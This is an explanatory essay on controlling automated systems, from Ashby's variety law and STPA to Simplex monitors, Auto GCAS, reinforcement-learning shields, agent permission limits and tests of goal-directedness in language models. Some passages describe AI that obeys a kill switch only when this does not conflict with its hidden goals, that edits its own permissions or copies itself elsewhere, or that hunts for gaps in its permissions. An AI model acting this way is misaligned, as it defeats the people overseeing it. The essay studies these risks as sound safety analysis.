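No outcome appears twice in any of the three steering columns. A regulator that always steers left will therefore get three different outcomes from the three rows. With two steering moves it can reduce these to two, and it needs all three moves to keep the cart on the line every time. In general, if no column repeats an outcome, a regulator with *c* moves facing *r* disturbances can't get fewer than *r/c* outcomes. Ashby measured variety by the logarithm of the number of possibilities, which turns the division into a subtraction:

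V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(regulator's moves)

This is the *law of requisite variety*. The regulator also needs information about which disturbance has occurred, so Ashby added that its capacity to regulate can't exceed its capacity to carry information.

The stop column is different because it has the same outcome in every row. Ashby extended the law to columns with repeated outcomes. If each outcome appears *k* times in a column, the minimum falls by a further log *k*. For a regulator that always stops, the minimum is log 3 − log 3 − log 1 = 0, which means a single outcome. The regulator needs only one move to achieve this, and it needs no information about the bump.

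The gap is much larger for cart B's daily plan. Choosing one of the 3,628,800 orders for ten deliveries takes about 22 bits of information, while choosing between "stop" and "carry on" takes one bit. Engineers rely on the same difference when they add a simple backup controller to a complex machine, since the backup only has to keep the machine out of danger.

Stopping is easy for the supervisor because the brakes handle most of the differences between situations. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an online introduction, calls anything that reduces variety without a decision by the regulator "buffering". Ashby's example was a tortoise's shell, which protects against bites and blows alike, while a fencer without armour has to parry each thrust differently. But a shell only helps if its one response is good enough in every case. Stopping is not good enough in front of a fire door, and an aeroplane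 in flight has no single response that is good enough in every case.

### The ISO/IEC conditions for AI systems

ISO/IEC set two conditions for controllability: a system can show its state, and it can accept and carry out instructions. These resemble Kalman's two properties but are weaker. Kalman's definition requires that inputs can bring the system to every state, while ISO/IEC require only that it can reach certain *target states*, a limited set that the people affected have agreed to accept. The system also has to show only as much of its state as the controller needs to do the job. To stop cart B, a supervisor needs to see little more than whether it is moving.

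The designers decide what counts as a state. For a cart, they divide the continuous range of speeds, positions and battery charges into a few states, such as driving, loading and stopped. ISO/IEC recommend that each state be relevant to the system's job, last long enough to test, be visible to qualified people, for example in a log, and be reachable through defined operations. "Turning the front wheel by 2 degrees" would be a poor choice because it ends before anyone could respond.

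A transition between states starts when a controller gives an instruction, the system meets a condition its designers set, or an outside event forces it. ISO/IEC distinguish conditions that are sufficient for a transition from those that are only necessary. Pressing the red button is sufficient to stop the cart. Turning the key to manual is necessary to drive it by hand, but the cart does not move until the supervisor also pushes the joystick.

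Some transitions also include a period of adaptation. When a vehicle speeds up, air resistance and stability change, and its subsystems adjust until it is steady at the new speed. If a transition fails, ISO/IEC suggest that the system can return to its original state and then either try again or stay there. That makes sense for a failed software update, but it would be a bad rule for a failed stop because the cart would keep driving. Engineers therefore need a second way to stop it.

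A controller rarely needs every control point at once. The *span of control* is the set of control points that serves a particular purpose. To clear an aisle, the supervisor needs the stop button, the key and the joystick, but not the screen with the delivery list. ISO/IEC consider control effective only if the controller uses the correct span, the control works as intended and its side effects are acceptable. They also cover the resources that control requires. A controller can use ordinary functions as well as purpose-built ones. A supervisor could empty an aisle by giving the cart a delivery at the other end of the building, but only if the route planner is working properly.

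Transferring control takes two steps. In *disengagement* one controller releases a set of control points, and in *engagement* another takes them over, possibly with a confirmation. If the fleet software releases the steering before the supervisor has hold of the joystick, nobody is steering. If it releases the steering afterwards, the two may briefly give conflicting commands. For a slow cart, the simplest solution is to stop the cart before transferring control.

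ISO/IEC call a system *out of control* if it is in an unsafe state and can't receive or carry out feasible instructions. The causes they list include broken communications, a shortage of resources and security problems. Suppose cart B drives into a cold store with metal walls and loses its radio link. The fleet software can no longer reach it, but someone standing next to it can still press the button. Whether the cart is out of control therefore depends on which control points still work. The designers can also make the cart stop by itself after two seconds without a signal.

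This is much milder than "loss of control" in debates about advanced AI, because the cart is back under control as soon as someone pushes it out of the cold store. The *International AI Safety Report*, for example, uses the term for AI systems that operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it.

### Accidents as failures of control

A machine that accepts instructions correctly can still be dangerous if the controller misunderstands it. MIT course slides list four things a controller needs: a goal, the ability to change the system's state, the ability to observe that state, and a model of the system. ISO/IEC's two conditions cover changing and observing the state, but the goal and the model belong to the controller.

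The slides present STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), a theory of accidents by Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT. Leveson's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) criticises the usual practice of explaining an accident as a chain of events that starts with a broken part or a human error. Accidents can also come from the way parts interact, even when every part works as designed. Leveson's examples include the losses of the Ariane 5 rocket and the Mars Polar Lander.

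The 1995 crash of an American Airlines Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, shows how much the interface can matter. The pilot wanted to approach via a radio beacon called Rozo, which the chart labelled "R", and typed R into the flight computer. The computer used that letter for a different beacon, Romeo, near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned towards mountains. Leveson lists seven explanations that each fit these facts, from pilot error and poor training to the lack of a worldwide standard for navigation databases. In ISO/IEC's terms, the computer accepted the instruction and carried it out. But it didn't show the pilot that a nearer beacon had the same label.

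In STAMP, safety means keeping a system within a set of constraints, and accidents happen when the controls fail to enforce them. A controller, human or automatic, bases its commands on a *process model*, its picture of what the system is doing, and feedback keeps that picture up to date. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) defines risk by how well the controls enforce the constraints, whereas the Pentagon's safety standard normally combines severity with probability. Leveson argues that software causes losses by doing exactly what its developers intended in a situation where that is unsafe, rather than by wearing out or breaking as a valve does. For example, the control software involved in the explosion at Shell's Moerdijk plant had deliberate features that made the reaction harder for operators to control. Leveson expects AI in process control to make the operators'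 job harder still.

STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), the method based on STAMP, has four steps. For cart B, the engineers would first name the losses they want to prevent, such as an injury, and the hazards that could lead to them, such as the cart moving towards a person. They would then draw the control structure, with the supervisor's commands going one way and the feedback from the cart going the other. In the third step, they would look for unsafe versions of each command. There are four types:

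| Type of unsafe control action | Example with the stop button |
|---|---|
| Missing when necessary | Someone steps into the aisle and nobody presses the button |
| Given when unnecessary | A visitor presses it and the cart blocks a fire door |
| Wrong timing | The supervisor presses it three seconds too late |
| Wrong duration | Someone releases it while the aisle is still wet |

In the last step, they would work out how each could happen. Perhaps nobody pressed the button because the fleet screen was ten seconds behind and showed the cart in another aisle. The button, the brakes and the supervisor all worked, so inspecting each separately would not have revealed the problem.

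*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to AI. It takes a simple structure in which people control a process that contains an AI system, and examines how features of AI could cause the controller, process, sensors or actuators to fail. Most of these failures can happen without the AI being hostile. For example, an AI system may work too fast for people to intervene, or become so valuable that they hesitate to switch it off.

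In one scenario, an AI system with a kill switch has different goals from the ones its designer intended, and complies with commands only when they don't interfere with its actual goals. Barrett and colleagues classify this as a failure of the controller's process model, because the controller assumed the system had the intended goals. This classification is useful because the people in charge would think they had a working switch, and a test in which the system had no reason to resist would reinforce that mistaken belief.

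The framework helps organise these concerns but does less to resolve them. It doesn't address alignment, the problem of giving AI systems the right goals, and it leaves out self-modifying systems and structures with several AI agents. Barrett and colleagues did not compare STPA with other methods, and they call its use for AI at least as capable as people an open question. They suggest that modelling a system nobody could control might still be worthwhile, because its designers could decide not to build it after seeing the model.

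### States that nobody identified

The hardest case for the interface view is a machine with unknown states, such as a deep-learning system. ISO/IEC admits that such states can always exist, which is awkward because its specification is where it asks designers to identify states and counts uncertain ones as unsafe.

A neural network is observable in the sense that its developers can record every number inside it while it runs. But ISO/IEC call for states that mean something for the system's job, and developers mostly can't tell what the numbers mean, a problem that more measurements would not solve.

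Testing a system from outside can miss rare failures. Suppose one trip in 10,000 puts the cart's network into a state in which it does not respond to people in the aisle. A thousand test trips would have about a 90 per cent chance of missing this state, and 30,000 would still have about a 5 per cent chance. Both figures assume that the test trips resemble real ones. Kalman's theorem doesn't apply directly to neural networks, because they are not linear, but the tanks illustrate a similar danger. A part of the system that has no effect on the outputs during the tests can still cause a flood later.

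A related weakness of Ramadge and Wonham's guarantee is that it depends on a complete list of what the machine can do. If someone leaves an event out, a specification can pass the test when it should fail. Making the list is manageable for a cart, since its wheels and the walls limit its movements whatever its network computes. It is much harder for a software agent that can write and run its own programs.

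These problems affect stopping less than steering. The red button still stops cart B when its network is in a state that nobody has identified, because the signal doesn't pass through the network. A "pause" command that the cart's own planning software has to read and obey might not work in that state. For machines that learn, a control point's independence from the part nobody understands therefore matters more than its mere existence.

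Even an independent switch controls only what it is connected to. If cart B's software has already ordered three other carts into the dock, cutting the power to cart B will not stop them. All the theories in this section also assume that the interface, whether described by Kalman's matrices, the list of controllable events or the columns of Ashby's table, stays the same while the machine runs. An agent that can edit its own permissions or copy itself to another computer could change that interface. Engineers can try to keep the control points out of its reach, but they need to know what the agent is likely to do to judge how much protection is enough. The interface view therefore works well for both carts, but for a capable software agent, engineers also need to consider what is inside the machine.

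## Limiting a complex system with a simple, verified one

Engineers can let an unpredictable machine act freely while a simpler device monitors it and takes over just before the situation becomes dangerous. They then need to thoroughly verify only the simpler device, and do not always need to know what the machine will do next.

### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" (2001). In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha (2008) explains the principle with two programs that sort a list. One is slow, but engineers have proved that it sorts correctly. The other is fast but too complicated to verify. The fast program runs first, isolated so that it can rearrange items but can't add, change or delete any. A checker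 then goes through the result once to see whether it is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead. The final list is always correct, because checking an order is much easier than producing one.

Moving machines are harder to check because nobody can tell from a single steering command whether it is correct. Sha's method instead checks where the command would take the machine. It allows the command if the backup controller could still recover from there, even if the command is a poor one.

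On cart B, the complex controller is the route-planning software. (Control engineers also use "controller" for a program that drives a machine.) The backup controller only brakes. A monitor reads the cart's speed and its distance from the nearest obstacle, and a switch connects one of the two controllers to the motors. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, a tutorial on such designs, give a procedure that the cart would repeat many times a second:

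1. The complex controller proposes a command, such as "full speed ahead".
2. The monitor calculates where the cart would be at the next check if it followed the command.
3. The monitor works out whether the backup could still stop the cart in time from there.
4. If it could, the switch passes the command on. If not, the switch connects the backup.

The third step matters most because a state is safe only if it also does not lead to harm later. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything, but braking cannot prevent a crash. A monitor that waited for a violation would always act too late to prevent it.

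The Boeing 777 uses the same principle. It has a sophisticated normal flight controller and a secondary one that uses the 747's control laws, which by 2008 had been in use for over 25 years. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the conditions that the secondary one can handle.

### How much room the cart needs

Suppose cart B is carrying a tall stack of boxes, so it can brake at only 1 metre per second squared without tipping them over. The brakes engage 0.2 seconds after the monitor detects a problem. With speed *v*, delay *τ* and braking *a*, the cart needs a distance of

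d = vτ + v²/2a

At 2 metres per second, the cart travels 0.4 metres during the delay and 2.0 metres while braking, or 2.4 metres in total. The monitor must therefore switch to the backup before an obstacle is that close. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the cart travels 0.2 metres between checks, so it must brake at any check that finds an obstacle less than 2.6 metres away.

A longer delay or weaker brakes leave the cart less room. The table shows the effect in a loading dock 10 metres deep with a solid back wall, ignoring the time between checks. The last column gives the highest speed, rounded down, at which the cart can stop within 2.4 metres.

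| Delay | Braking | Stopping distance from 2 m/s | Depth usable at 2 m/s | Top speed with 2.4 m clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 s | 1 m/s² | 2.4 m | 7.6 m | 2.0 m/s |
| 0.5 s | 1 m/s² | 3.0 m | 7.0 m | 1.7 m/s |
| 0.2 s | 0.5 m/s² | 4.4 m | 5.6 m | 1.4 m/s |
| 0.5 s | 0.5 m/s² | 5.0 m | 5.0 m | 1.3 m/s |

With both the slower reaction and the weaker brakes, the cart can drive at full speed in only half the dock and has to move slowly through the rest.

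These figures assume that the obstacle stands still. The cart takes 2.2 seconds to stop, and someone walking towards it at 1.5 metres per second covers 3.3 metres in that time. To ensure that the cart stops before reaching them, the monitor would have to act when they are 5.7 metres away. In a busy warehouse that would stop the cart constantly, but with the shorter distance the cart could hit someone even if every part worked as designed.

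### What engineers still have to verify

Sha lists three things to prove. Faults in the complex software must not be able to corrupt the backup or the switching software. The backup must run on time, even if the route planner is using too much processor time. And the backup must work correctly under every fault the engineers have assumed could happen.

The last condition depends on how complete the list of faults is. *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis* (Crenshaw, 2008), a dissertation supervised by Sha, gives the example of an early Simplex demonstration that kept a rod balanced upright on a small cart while developers loaded untested control programs. It could not have done so if a sensor had failed. Crenshaw later worked on a laboratory's model cars, which sometimes collided because the camera system got their positions wrong. The improved camera system also gave a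 confidence level for each position, so that other software could stop any car whose position was uncertain. This applies ISO/IEC's rule that an uncertain state counts as unsafe.

Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) prove in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that engineers need not verify the backup in advance if a monitor checks its plans during operation. The backup, which may be a neural network, proposes an escape plan, and the monitor simulates the plan before accepting it. If a new plan fails the check, the machine can follow the last one that passed. This approach requires the simulation to be accurate and fast.

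Whichever method they choose, engineers need to know which states the backup can recover from. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) identifies this as the main constraint on switching rules. The backup takes over unnecessarily if engineers underestimate the range of recoverable states, and too late if they overestimate it.

The monitor also needs a rule for when to hand control back. If it does so as soon as the cart is safe, the route planner may speed up and immediately trigger another intervention, making the cart jerk along the aisle. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the complex controller regains control only once the system is both safe and stable.

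### The F-16's record

In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out while turning an F-16 at almost nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Then the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Auto GCAS continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it pulled up immediately, and acts when that path, plus a safety buffer, meets the terrain. Hobbs and colleagues describe this as the same architecture, with the pilot as the complex controller.

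The Air Force Research Laboratory, in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, credits Auto GCAS with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. The manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, counts 12 saves and 13 pilots in *Auto GCAS*. Weber (2024) reports in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* that flying a controllable aircraft into the ground accounts for 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths. The laboratory says that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 per cent of these crashes, but confirming that would also require a count of the crashes it failed to prevent.

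The designers put doing no harm first, not interfering second, and preventing collisions third. Their main worry was *nuisance activations*, when the system pulls up although the pilot has the situation under control. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground at various angles and speeds, and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, the designers decided not to count an activation as a nuisance if it came less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment, because an alert pilot would already have acted by then.

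One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots switch the system off. Hobbs and colleagues report that having an off switch made pilots trust the system more. Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe* describes changes since 2010 to the predictions, altitude buffers and pilot interface, made partly to reduce nuisance activations. The published tallies count only saves, so they do not show how often the system has pulled up needlessly in service or how often pilots have turned it off.

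Auto GCAS also has to detect when its own manoeuvre would be dangerous. It stays inactive during landing and aerial refuelling, and when a system it relies on has failed, since a navigation fault could otherwise make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull into the ground. Safety manoeuvres can also be dangerous in road vehicles, as when a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian while pulling over in 2023.

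### What the aviation standard requires

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) sets out requirements for such designs, mainly on unmanned aircraft. ASTM is an international standards organisation. Designers must work out the *coverage* of their system, which is the set of conditions in which some monitor can detect misbehaviour and some backup can deal with it:

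coverage = (R₁ ∪ R₂ ∪ …) ∩ (M₁ ∪ M₂ ∪ …)

Each *R* is the set of conditions that one backup can handle, and each *M* is the set in which one monitor works. Suppose cart B's brakes work everywhere except on an icy ramp, and its scanner, mounted at ankle height, can't detect table tops. The coverage then excludes the ramp and the packing tables, so the cart is not allowed near either.

Designers must also account for every delay, from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery, and must detect failures in the monitor and the backup. Keeping false alarms to an acceptable rate is only recommended. That seems too weak given the experience with the F-16, at least for systems that a person can turn off.

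In return, developers can use software that they could not certify by the usual methods, and can update it later with less recertification. ASTM adds that developers should not use the monitor to make up for a badly designed complex function.

### Shields for machines that learn

A monitor can also protect a machine that is still learning. In *reinforcement learning*, a program tries out actions and comes to favour those that earn the most reward, so a cart might hit shelves before it learns to avoid them. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) add a *shield* that blocks unsafe actions both during training and afterwards. The shield can either give the learner a list of safe actions or check each action the learner chooses and replace the unsafe ones.

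Alshiekh and colleagues compute the shield in advance by modelling the machine and its surroundings as players in a game. The machine has to avoid every state from which the surroundings could force it into an unsafe one. Suppose a cart moves in whole squares and can change its speed by at most one square per step. It is moving at one square per step, with two free squares between it and a wall. If it speeds up to two, it will end this step against the wall and hit it on the next, because it can only slow to one. The shield therefore forbids speeding up. With three free squares, the shield allows the cart to speed up, because it can then slow to one and then to zero before hitting the wall. Like Ramadge and Wonham's supervisors, the shield forbids as little as possible.

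The shield needs a model of the surroundings, which can be coarse as long as it is conservative. But people often use reinforcement learning when they have no good model. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) estimate a range for each unknown probability from samples and build a shield based on the worst value in each range.

Suppose the warehouse accepts a 1 per cent chance of a skid per trip, and test drives put the chance in a wet aisle between 0.5 and 2 per cent. If the alternative route carries no risk, the shield lets the cart pick the wet aisle with a probability of at most one half, since half of 2 per cent is 1 per cent. If more test drives narrow the range to between 0.5 and 0.9 per cent, the cart can take the wet aisle every time. The guarantee holds with high confidence, but not with certainty. Hamel-De le Court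 and colleagues also show that shields based on single best estimates can break the safety limit.

Other recent work makes shields easier to build or extends the idea to perception. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides tools that automatically generate the model from a simulated grid world, such as one with a slippery path beside lava. This works because the simulator already contains the rules of its world, and nobody has such a set of rules for a real warehouse. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) addresses perception, which matters because a stopping rule only helps if the cart detects the person in front of it. It pairs learned perception software with a safety component, and the two cooperate.

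### Which rules a monitor can enforce

Some rules are beyond any monitor that can only watch and halt. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, considered monitors that observe a program's steps and stop it when it is about to break a rule. Such a monitor does not know what the program would do later, or what it would have done in other circumstances. Schneider proved that it can enforce a rule only if the rule is a *safety property*, which means that every violation becomes definite at some step and nothing afterwards can undo it. If Γ is the set of permitted runs and σ is a run that breaks the rule, then

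σ ∉ Γ ⇒ there is a step i such that, for every continuation τ, σ[..i]τ ∉ Γ

where σ[..i] is the first *i* steps of the run.

A monitor can enforce the rule that a program may not send messages after reading a file. It only has to remember whether the program has read a file and, if so, halt it when it tries to send something. But it can't enforce a rule that every customer who pays must eventually get the service. However long the customer has waited, the seller might still deliver later, so there is no point at which the rule has definitely been broken. Halting the seller's program would only guarantee that the customer never gets the service.

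Even some safety properties can't be enforced by halting a program. Suppose nobody may wait more than ten seconds for a shared printer. A violation is definite once ten seconds have passed, but halting the program can't prevent it because time continues to pass. In Ramadge and Wonham's terms, the passing of time is an uncontrollable event.

### Permissions and spending limits for software agents

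A monitor can restrict a software agent by enforcing permissions, spending limits and lists of allowed actions. Suppose an agent orders supplies for the warehouse and may spend up to £500 a day. If every payment goes through one account, the monitor only has to keep a running total and block any purchase that would exceed the limit. This rule is as clear as the cart's stopping distance, and the monitor can enforce it without a model of how the agent works.

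But the limit does not cover most of what could go wrong. The agent might spend £40 on a cleaning fluid that gives off poisonous gas when mixed with the bleach on the next shelf. Speed and distance are enough to describe the cart's danger of collision, but nobody has a similarly short description of every harmful purchase, so nobody can calculate how close the agent is to making one.

The rule against sending messages after reading a file would prevent leaks of customer data only if the monitor recognises every way of sending. Schneider warns that some may be "buried deep within the bowels of the target". For an agent with a web browser, merely opening a web address can pass on data. The rule would also stop the agent from answering a customer whose order it had just looked up. The warehouse's actual aim is to keep private data from influencing messages to outsiders. No monitor of Schneider's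 kind can enforce exactly that, because whether the data influenced a message depends on what the agent would have written if the data had been different.

The usual solution is to enforce a stricter rule that is easier to check, such as a list of 12 approved suppliers. Schneider points out that enforcing a stricter rule also enforces the looser one, but may forbid harmless behaviour, and that the strictest rule forbids everything. A short list of allowed actions therefore suits an agent with a narrow job much better than it suits a general assistant.

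Agents also need a counterpart to braking, because halting one halfway through a transfer of stock records may leave the database in a worse state than letting it finish. STRATUS, the cloud-repair system that rolls back unsuccessful changes, comes closer to having a real backup controller. Its safe region consists of the states from which it can still undo its work, so it makes sense that it refuses irreversible actions.

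The guarantee for cart B holds whatever the route planner does, even if it deliberately steers at people, as long as the scanner and brakes work and the calculation is correct. A list of permissions with a gap in it offers no such protection. A faulty program might hit the gap only rarely and by accident, but an agent that tries one method after another until its task succeeds is much more likely to find it.

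## How theorists test whether a system is an agent

Theorists who worry that an agent will find the gaps in its permissions often treat agents as a different kind of machine, rather than as the most automated machines. The difference is hard to test because an observer can see what a machine does but not why it does it.

### Dennett's stances and the thermostat

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thinks people are justified in attributing goals to a system when that helps them predict its behaviour. Someone who takes what he calls the *intentional stance* treats the system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and asks what such an agent would do. They could instead take the *physical stance* and predict its behaviour from the laws of physics and what the system is made of.

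*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of Dennett's examples. Newton's laws explain why a falling stone follows a parabola, while saying that it "wants" to reach the ground does not. For a program that plays the board game Go, a mechanical description would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it is trying to win" is short and predicts a lot. A thermostat is in between, because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple.

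Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, define an autonomous agent as a system that is part of an environment, senses it, and acts on it over time. The agent acts to pursue its own agenda, which a designer may have given it, and its actions affect what it senses later. A payroll program fails this test because its output does not normally affect its later input, and because it stops after each run. A thermostat passes, and Franklin and Graesser accept that result.

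Both carts also pass. The cart that drives forward for 12 seconds and then turns left fails because it senses nothing. For these machines, the definition makes the same distinction as control engineers make between closed and open loops, so it does not separate cart A from cart B. Franklin and Graesser themselves thought the class was too large to be useful without further requirements. The dispute has continued, and *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) traces the lack of consensus to the term's early days.

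### Comparing a rule with a goal

Orseau and colleagues turned Dennett's idea into a calculation. An observer records what a system senses and does, then tries to explain the record in two ways. A *device* model is a fixed rule that links each situation to an action. An *agent* model is a goal, together with the assumption that the system usually takes the best action for reaching it. Each model gives the recorded behaviour a probability. If the observer starts with no preference between them, Bayes' rule gives

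P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

Suppose both carts normally drive down aisle 4 to the packing tables, and then someone leaves a pallet in the aisle. Each time the observer looks, a cart is driving on, turning or waiting. The device model predicts that a cart will keep to its usual path and wait while something blocks it. The agent model predicts that it will take the shortest open route to the tables. To allow for errors, both models assign a probability of 0.9 to the action they predict and 0.05 to each of the other two.

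| Observed behaviour | Probability under the device model | Probability under the agent model | Probability that the cart is an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either cart makes three ordinary moves | 0.9³ = 0.729 | 0.9³ = 0.729 | 0.5 |
| Cart A waits three times | 0.9³ = 0.729 | 0.05³ = 0.000125 | 0.0002 |
| Cart B turns, drives on and turns into aisle 5 | 0.05³ = 0.000125 | 0.9³ = 0.729 | 0.9998 |

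On an ordinary day the models predict the same moves, so the observer could watch for a year and still assign a probability of 0.5. The pallet lets the observer tell the models apart because they predict different responses to it.

Orseau and colleagues used a larger set of models to judge whether a triangle moving around a grid was an agent or a device. The grid held four coloured balloons, each a possible goal, and the device models covered about 10¹⁴ rules. The calculation favoured an agent by about 940 to 1 when the triangle went straight to a balloon, and a device by hundreds of millions to one when it ran in circles for 25 steps. The triangle could count as an agent even when it was inefficient. It once took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, and the agent models still explained its path much better than any rule did.

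### Changing what the actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its way of acting if its actions influenced the world differently. The paper argues that a test based only on actual behaviour could mistakenly count a rock as an agent because it happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock would stay the same size if the pipe were wider, so it does not meet the definition.

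Their main example is a mouse on the middle square of three. It can go left or right, but because of ice it ends up on the side it chose only 75 per cent of the time. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 90 per cent. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it chooses left, 0.30. Now the experimenters move the cheese so that it is on the left 90 per cent of the time, and give the mouse enough trials to learn this. The two chances swap, and a mouse that is after the cheese starts going left. It should also switch if the cheese stays put and the ice changes so that the mouse usually slips to the wrong side.

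A further experiment distinguishes the mouse's goal from its means of reaching it. If the experimenters make the mouse's chance of getting cheese independent of where it ends up, it no longer has a reason to adjust to the ice, because its position was only a means to the cheese. Kenton and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a series of such experiments correctly identifies every decision in a system and the goal it serves. The strongest assumption is that agents always respond optimally to each change, which real mice and software often don't do.

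To apply this test to a thermostat, suppose someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat still switches the heater on when the room is cold, and the room gets colder. The thermostat does not adapt, so it is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat and its designers together count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them.

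They treat programs trained by reinforcement learning in the same way. Once developers freeze such a program, it generally does not adapt if the effects of its actions change, so it is not an agent by itself. The training process is an agent, because it would have produced a different program if those effects had been different during training. However, a language model with frozen weights can still read in its instructions that a command now deletes files instead of copying them, and choose another command. By this test, it can be an agent within a single conversation.

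Cart A fails in the same way as the thermostat. If a mechanic crosses its steering wires, each correction pushes it further from the line. Cart B's steering loop would fail too, but its route planner passes. When staff mark aisle 4 as a dead end on the map, the planner stops routing through it. Cart B is therefore an agent in planning routes, though its steering is only a device.

### A score instead of a yes or no

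In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) found a weakness in this test. Whoever models the system has to label some variables as "mechanisms", such as the slipperiness of the ice, and nothing in the theory determines which ones. The same mouse counts as an agent only in a model with these labels. They also wanted to measure goal-directedness by degree, and returned to Dennett's idea that a goal is worth attributing if it helps predict the system's behaviour.

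Their measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, starts from a possible goal. For each level of success at that goal, it takes the most random behaviour that would achieve it, so as to assume as little as possible about the system. It then picks whichever of these behaviours best predicts the real one, and measures how much better it predicts than pure chance. Suppose a mouse sees where the cheese is and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. In natural logarithms, its score is

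0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that always avoids the cheese gets the same score, because the cheese predicts its behaviour equally well. A mouse that moves at random scores 0. If the mouse's choice can't affect whether it gets the cheese, its score for that goal is always 0.

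MacDermott and colleagues tried this on a simulated grid with a cliff along one edge. A program that acted at random in 10 per cent of its moves scored 2.4 for the intended goal, and one that did so in half of them scored 0.2. In another experiment, the programs always behaved optimally, but the researchers enlarged the target area. The score fell from 37.8 with one target square to 16.8 with three, because reaching an easy target is weaker evidence of aiming at it. (With four squares it rose slightly, to 18.9.)

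When the researchers let the algorithm search for whichever goal fitted best, the score stayed between about 32 and 35 for every size of target. The programs always headed for the nearest target squares, so they appeared to pursue only those. This matters to safety engineers because the goal that best fits a machine's behaviour may be narrower than its actual goal. In this case, the difference would show only when something blocked the nearest squares.

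### Measuring language models

A system that fails at a task may be unable to do it or may not be making full use of its abilities. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate these by first measuring each ability on its own:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

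In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, with an error of about 10 per cent each time. Suppose two random blocks make a tower of 15 centimetres, the model measures well enough to build one of 17, and it actually builds one of 16. Its score is (16 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.5.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, 30 times for each combination of task and number of blocks. Most did not make full use of their abilities. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then continued the task after measuring each one once. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but not enough to bring its performance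 up to its abilities.

The models kept roughly the same order across the four main tasks, which suggests that the score measures something stable. But the models date from spring 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to current agents. The method also measures only how well a model pursues the goal in its instructions. A model trained to keep its answers short might score badly because it was pursuing brevity instead.

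In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined a model's internals as well as its behaviour. They had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B navigate grid mazes one move at a time. In one maze, the model needed a key to open a door, and it succeeded every time. The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from its training data that keys lead to progress in games.

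They also trained a small program to reconstruct, from the model's internal activity, where the model represented walls, open squares, itself and the goal. The maps were blurry, with about 70 per cent of squares correct. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on the reconstructed map. Many of the failures may therefore come from pursuing the goal with an inaccurate map. Someone observing only the behaviour would count those failures as evidence against goal-directedness. But simple edits to the internal activity did not reliably change the model's moves, so the researchers could not show that the model was using the map they had found.

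*Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents* (2026) applies a test closer to Kenton and colleagues'. It changes one fact that should decide an agent's action, such as a veto or something in its memory, and checks whether the action changes accordingly. It also changes irrelevant details, which should not affect the action. The test scores only the action, not the agent's explanation, which is sensible because a model can write a good reason for an action it would have taken anyway.

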